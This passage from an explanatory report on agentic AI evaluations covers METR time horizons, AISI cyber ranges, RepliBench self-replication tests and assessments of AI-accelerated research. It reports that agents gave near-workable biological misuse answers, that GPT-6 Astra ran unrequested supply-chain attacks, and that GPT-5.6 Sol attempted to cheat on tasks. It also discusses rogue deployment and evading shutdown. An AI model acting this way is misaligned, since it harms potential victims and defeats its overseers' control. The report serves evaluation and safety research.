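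Provatas and colleagues attribute the gain to planning, tools and reasoning over several steps, but they did not test these separately. Web search could account for much of it. WMDP is public, so a search might even turn up the question itself. Agents typically took about five steps, and longer runs did not bring steadily better results. Extra steps help only if the agent uses them to find and fix a mistake, and some agents kept repeating the same searches and analyses without reaching anything new.

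A multiple-choice question does not become an agentic test of the kind ABC-Bench provides because an agent answers it. Biomni-A1 still had to pick one of four answers, and the experiment did not test whether it could complete a project.

In a second comparison, Provatas and colleagues tested refusals using ten kinds of request related to biological misuse. They graded responses from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (something resembling a workable process). All 20 responses from two agents, Biomni and K-Dense Analyst, scored 2 or 3. Three ordinary chat models refused in 23 of their 30 responses.

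They take this as evidence that scaffolds weaken refusals, perhaps by breaking a harmful request into steps that look harmless. The evidence is weak because the agents and the chat models were different systems. Provatas and colleagues used the public web versions and could not see the agents' hidden instructions. The result also depended heavily on the choice of chat model, since Grok 4.1 gave five of the seven responses that were not refusals. Some of the prompts also began as drafts that the two agents and Grok helped write. A fairer test would put the same requests to one model with and without a scaffold, as Provatas and colleagues did with WMDP.

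### When the set-up changes the meaning of a score

Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that the choices evaluators make in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting an agentic test affect what its result implies about risk, and that evaluators often leave those choices unstated. They draw on their own evaluations, and three of the four researchers also worked on the RAND study. For example, a reader who saw only Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design would not know that the model had refused most of the attempts.

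The wording of the instructions can change which skill a task measures. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that early prompts often included the scientists' own choice of method, so the task tested only whether the agent could implement that method, not whether it could find one. When the instructions were too vague, several different results could count as correct, which made grading difficult. Revising the tasks also revealed bugs in the scientists' reference code that peer reviewers had missed. A grader that relied on that code could have marked correct work as wrong.

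An agent can also get the right result without doing the work. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents that analyse biological data on benchmark tasks after removing or reversing the evidence that was supposed to lead to the answer. The agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer. The benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit after the evidence had gone. Some of what looks like skill at analysis may therefore be knowledge the model already had, which a knowledge benchmark measures more easily.

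One remedy is to grade the process as well as the result. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends withholding full credit from a correct answer if the agent skipped required tools, invented evidence or left a workflow that nobody can rerun. This makes sense for judging scientific work but fits tests of danger less well, because an attacker with a working design has no reason to care whether the agent calculated it or remembered it. The difference matters when evaluators want to predict what the agent could do on a new problem, where it has no answer to remember. They then need tasks with unpublished answers, or versions of the same task with different data, to check whether the agent's answer changes when it should.

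### What a failed run leaves open

A model can know everything a task requires and still fail an agentic test. It may refuse, enter the wrong name for a laboratory plate, mishandle a file or repeat the same search until it runs out of steps. Someone working with the model could prevent many of these failures.

One person's help could make a large difference to an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps in a job but always fails the tenth, perhaps because it cannot operate one program. Its success rate on the whole job is zero. If a person reliably does that step, the rate rises to 0.99⁹, or about 91%. An evaluator who scored only finished jobs could not tell this agent from one that can do nothing. Partial credit and a record of where each run stopped help distinguish them.

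Many threat models involve this kind of cooperation. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They want benchmarks that follow the structure of the task and measure how well a model guides a person through its key parts. Participants in the novice trial gained much less from the models than experts had predicted, which is a reason for caution about such claims, but those participants were beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists two factors among those that determine how dangerous a biological AI system is: the user's expertise and whether anyone can physically carry out the system's designs. The Virology Capabilities Test may be more informative about how much a model would help a trained biologist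 who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge than a test of whether the model can program a robot.

Knowledge benchmarks can track progress only while some of their questions are still hard enough to distinguish between models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent progress has been concentrated on a harder group of tasks that still separates the models and that researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk. A developer who dropped knowledge benchmarks because the average score had stopped moving would miss that progress.

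## How is an agent's autonomy turned into a number?

Scores from different agentic tests are hard to compare. A pass rate on a set of cloning tasks, or a perfect score on ABC-Bench's robot script, doesn't show how large a job an agent could finish in general. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

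A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing people, then running the agent

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
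2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of the human time on the other. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is the same distance, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.
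4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR times skilled people who are new to the task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project could be much faster.

A task must also be a single piece of work that is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

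The human times are noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

### Four hours at 50%, 48 minutes at 80%

The fitted curve has this formula:

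> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the task's human time, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability is exactly one half. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of b but not the curve.)

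Take an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so log₂ h − log₂ t = 2 and

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 0.77

The agent completes one-hour tasks about 77% of the time. By the same calculation, it completes 16-hour tasks about 23% of the time.

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the probability is 0.8. Rearranging the formula gives

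> log₂ h − log₂ t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / b = 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31

The 80% horizon is thus 2.31 doublings below four hours, or about 48 minutes. It is a fifth of the 50% horizon because the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve would have a much longer 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Task length if b = 0.6 | Task length if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
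| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 17 minutes |

The gap can be even wider for real models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success, but METR's figures imply only about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

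A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon on the original set of tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again on the same task would often give the same result.

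### From four minutes to twelve hours

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations.

These changes shifted some estimates substantially, although the models were the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

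On March 3 METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its curve-fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the table below, the readings up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
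| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

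The speed of the trend depends on which models METR includes. All three estimates below end with Claude Opus 4.5, and the longest series uses older measurements for pre-2023 models.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2024, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89. The March correction should also lengthen the doubling times somewhat, because it lowered the horizons of the strongest models and tended to raise those of the weakest.

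*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better than GPT-4, yet their intervals overlap substantially. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the intervals mostly reflect how much a reading could change with different tasks, and when two models attempt the same tasks, much of that variation affects both.

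The critique is right about short periods, though. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 reading: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Nobody can tell from a few readings this noisy whether progress sped up over the winter.

The long-term trend is much more certain. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval, 6.9 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its own, five hours, the horizon would still have doubled about every six and a half months between March 2023 and February 2026.

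*How to game the METR plot* instead points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. An AI company could have lengthened its models' measured horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR later recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had published in full, about 15% of the set, and most of the horizons changed by no more than 10%. This makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for the trend, but it doesn't rule out training on similar problems.

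### Why do readings above 16 hours break down?

METR can find where an agent's success rate drops to 50% only if it has tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it had too few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

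With so few long tasks, better results on short ones can lower an agent's estimated 50% horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A large set of long tasks would keep the curve from shifting this way.

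Other reasonable choices also lowered the Opus 4.6 reading:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat short-task failures as successes | 9 hours |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The public tasks made a large difference because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few machine-learning research problems, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. The adjustment for noise is very uncertain. All of these estimates fall within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, but together they suggest that 12 hours is more likely too high than too low.

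At the start of September, Claude Mythos Preview was still the newest entry in METR's update log. Later that month, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. On November 20, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

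### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without seeing its code

METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode to test agents on software projects that would take a person weeks or months. As Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original program, read the documentation and see example tests. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one third that the agent never sees. The 25 programs include tools for data, cryptography and biology.

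The budgets are far larger than usual. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many coding benchmarks allow about $1 to $10. In 14 hours and for $251, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considers this nearly perfect, but its strict rule counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

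Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when MirrorCode launched in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs (quoted in Jack Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026).

MirrorCode shows that agents can finish some projects far longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, but it doesn't provide a reliable horizon above 16 hours, because its score is the share of programs solved and its human times are rough estimates. The original programs are also open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

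In a comment on *The Epoch Brief*, one reader objected that the programs are largely collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. If so, weeks of human work on MirrorCode resemble METR's thousand maths problems more than one long task. The objection is only partly right, because the agent also has to design a structure that holds the whole program together. But the original program gives the agent an exact specification and an immediate check on every piece, and few projects outside a benchmark have both.

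### Software tasks with no opponent

METR has good reasons to measure autonomy in general instead of testing only for particular dangers. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge each step requires. Later studies of cloning and biological software suggested the same. METR also found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. A scale based on human time can track models for years, long after any single task would have saturated.

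A longer horizon is a warning sign for any threat model in which an AI system must carry out a long technical project by itself. It doesn't show which dangerous projects the system could complete, because the tasks are mostly ordinary software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 12-hour horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of what a system could do in a virology laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute calculates a separate horizon even for hacking.

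In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose serious risks. He bases part of his case on limitations listed in the original paper: every task can be scored automatically, none involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and biased.

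These limitations matter a great deal when judging how dangerous an agent is. An intruder in a company's network faces defenders who change passwords, disconnect machines and watch for suspicious activity, so a clumsy command that delays an agent by a few minutes in a METR task could end a real attack. But Witkin goes too far, because an agent that can't complete a four-hour software task under easy conditions is unlikely to complete a similar one against an opponent. A short horizon is therefore useful evidence of an agent's limits, if the evaluators have elicited the model well. A long horizon mainly shows that harder tests are needed.

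Agents also do worse when no program can check the result. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

AI companies now publish some evidence from their own research. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

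In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

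METR's formula helps to explain why his figures look so low. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges, success rates of 46% and 35% imply a slope of about 0.46. The 80% horizon is then about 16 minutes and the 50% horizon about 2.2 hours. A fit to two points is very crude, but it shows how the same results can look weak or impressive depending on the success rate someone picks.

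Part of the remaining gap comes from extrapolating METR's chart to newer models. Another part comes from the human completion times, because METR's testers are new to each task while a company's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that this familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten. The rest of the gap is reasonable evidence that clean tasks overstate how well agents handle ordinary research.

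Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid rise in time horizons on METR's chart could partly reflect models moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

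*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For some goals, succeeding even occasionally would be transformative, so a small rise in the score could matter a great deal. By this argument, a model with twice the horizon is probably more capable, but not necessarily twice as dangerous.

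The success rate that matters also depends on the threat model. A criminal who can repeat an attack without being noticed may need only a 50% success rate. If each try were independent, five tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success, although GPT-5's record suggests that on many tasks an agent would fail all five. An AI system secretly trying to sabotage its developer would need to be much more reliable, because a single visible mistake could expose it. For that threat, even the 80% horizon probably overstates the length of tasks the system could complete reliably enough.

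## Which agentic tests do external evaluators run?

External evaluators use agentic tests to study four main dangers: cyberattacks, self-replication, the automation of AI research, and agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. Cyberattacks are the easiest to test directly, because evaluators can build a computer network and let an agent attack it. Evaluators mostly test parts of the other three and combine the results with other evidence.

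### Hacking tasks on a fixed budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a set of self-contained hacking tasks called the narrow cyber suite. In each task, an agent must find a weakness in a system and exploit it, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The tasks fit a threat model in which an attacker hands the technical work to an AI model, but they cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

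AISI turns the results into a time horizon much as METR does, but focuses on the 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

That figure applies only when the agent can use at most 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that the capped results understate what the new ones can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

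In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend.

AISI can't tell how much better Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because they can solve nearly all the tasks in its suite. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. METR's software results offer some support for the trend, since AISI calculates that they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% success. The two estimates aren't fully independent, though, because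 METR's set also includes cybersecurity tasks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts a multi-step attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These systems run physical equipment, such as the machinery in a power station.

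The agent starts with a foothold in the network, so the threat model is an intruder who has already got in. It can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks. A run counts as complete only if the agent finishes every step, but AISI also records how far incomplete runs get.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

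| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better at The Last Ones. If both had the same true success rate of around 45%, they would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of comparisons. The results are better evidence that both models can sometimes complete a long attack. If the steps were independent, completing all 32 steps 60% of the time would require a success rate of about 98% per step, including any retries. The same calculation for Cooling Tower gives about 84%, so its steps are probably harder.

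Both networks are small and undefended. The completions are therefore a serious warning for organisations that barely monitor their networks, but much weaker evidence of the risk to a bank with a full-time security team. AISI is developing new ranges and adding active defences to make the tests more realistic.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In AISI's ranges, the agent attacks the network because it was instructed to. The results show what a model can do for someone who wants to misuse it, but not whether it would attack anything without being instructed to.

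AISI reported evidence on that second question in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the scope of its task. Such attacks go through software or services the victims rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed one in 6.3% of runs. The tests were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous hacking activity, were switched off.

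Astra's higher rate of completing unrequested attacks could mean that it was more likely to start an attack, more skilled at finishing one, or both. Evaluators could test this by asking both models to carry out the same attack. If the models succeeded equally often when asked, the gap would come from how readily they start attacks on their own.

The rate also depends on the scenario, so it doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. But Astra attacked without being asked in more than a quarter of runs, which is a strong reason to limit an agent's access, whatever its user intends.

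### Why do the parts of self-replication not add up to the whole?

A model that could copy itself to new computers, pay for them and avoid being shut down would be very hard to stop. METR calls this rogue replication, and the 2023 test of GPT-4 was an early check for this ability.

AISI's approach is to test the components separately. In April 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a set of tests for early signs of the abilities a model would need to replicate on its own. The paper *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts:

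- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- copying the model's weights out of the systems that hold them
- installing and running the model on new computers
- keeping the copies running for a long time

Each part of the test contains several families of tasks, and the agent succeeds on a task if it achieves the stated result in a controlled environment. Models from early 2025 could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

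Success rates on self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems.

A model with a 60% average may be able to replicate itself much less than 60% of the time. If it succeeded at each of the four parts 60% of the time and the parts were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A model could also have a high average but never complete one of the parts. For example, a model that can do everything except pass a bank's identity check would score well but might be unable to pay for a server.

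An agent would also have to complete the full sequence while cloud companies close suspicious accounts and the police may investigate. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months because of this opposition. It expected that an agent would need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations before it could evade law enforcement or fraud teams.

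A human accomplice could remove some of these obstacles, for example by opening the account. RepliBench is therefore most useful for identifying which obstacles remain. A higher average score matters much more if the model has gained the last ability it lacked than if it has only become better at renting servers.

### From RE-Bench to five difficult tasks

AI systems that greatly speed up AI research could produce more capable and more dangerous successors before anyone knows how to control them. METR treats this as a possible step towards AI systems taking over, and looks for signs that AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast.

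In *RE-Bench*, METR's early test of the relevant skills, agents and human experts worked on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering and were scored on the quality of their solutions (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The agents worked fast but benefited much less from extra time than the experts did. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

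By late 2025, METR was using RE-Bench as one of three groups of tasks in its time-horizon measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also estimated an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later:

1. It measured the model's 50% horizon, about 2 hours 40 minutes.
2. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.
3. It extended the trend in OpenAI's models many times, varying the starting horizon and growth rate within plausible ranges.
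4. It took a value near the top of the results, the 97.5th percentile.

This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered 20 hours a safe upper limit. At that level, an agent would still fail at least half of the tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly on two such tasks, building a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and writing a text adventure game to a specification. It failed all five attempts at each.

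METR then had to link these horizons to a tenfold speed-up. It argued that people would still need to check and correct an agent's code, and that this alone would often take more than 10% of the time needed to write it. If people must still spend a share r of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is

> 1 / r

so at r = 0.1 the work goes at most ten times as fast, even if the agent takes no time at all. The argument is sound for as long as people need to check everything, but would fail if companies came to trust the agents enough to skip most of the checking.

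The forecast soon looked less cautious. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above the April figure. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models and used an older task set, so this result doesn't directly contradict it. But the result shows how quickly an upper limit based on past trends can become outdated, as METR had warned.

The next OpenAI model that METR tested was even harder to assess. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours when counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures, but at more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. It considered neither number reliable, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

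METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for ten business days. Its five tasks included the language-model training competition and a test of conceptual reasoning based on a dataset of rated arguments. METR also asked whether AI had already dramatically sped up research at Anthropic during the model's development. It did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its own policies.

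Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and says that it remains far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic reports that its internal measurements showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. Six weeks after the card came out in September, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, which were less reassuring.

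### From one release to a whole company

A test of one model before its release can't cover everything a developer's AI systems might do. Developers use their models internally before the public can, and some models never reach the public. The version that AISI or METR tests may also change, as Mythos Preview did. No set of tasks for a single model can directly measure how fast the whole company is progressing.

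METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared information about how staff used AI and how fast capabilities were improving.

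METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. To assess the agents' means, it used six benchmarks, information from the companies, evidence of real-world performance and eight open-ended challenges. These challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding a program, finding security vulnerabilities or making code run faster. They could complete software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker when the work required strategic judgement, staying hidden or predicting what an opponent would do.

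These weaknesses matter because a rogue deployment has to survive discovery. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR based this judgement on many kinds of evidence, not on a single test score. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

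Assessing the company also helped METR reach a firmer conclusion. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. The Frontier Risk Report still depended on information from the companies, but METR could compare four of them and test internal models itself. METR can also repeat the assessment at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

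METR ran a second exercise between August and October 2026. Its November 5 report covered only Anthropic, where it had worked for 11 weeks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe it had reached this point, and invited METR to examine the claim. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

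The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in METR's comparison, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this did not come from faster growth in training compute. Most of Anthropic's researchers still used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

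The index scores included three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's number was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator who tested only public models would have missed some of the speed-up. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has this limitation because it covers only public models.

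Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. In October, staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure very little weight because it came from quick, informal polls and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

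Has Anthropic reached its threshold? The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that it apparently had. METR's central estimates leave more room for doubt. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast:

> 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

This is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty extends well to either side of it. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the comparison period, before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a larger speed-up. But METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. The evidence supports a substantial acceleration, but it is too uncertain to show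 whether Anthropic is just above or just below its own threshold.

### Who grants access, and who can block the results?

External evaluators usually need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. They differ in how they get access and who publishes their findings.

| Evaluator | What it is | Access before release | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
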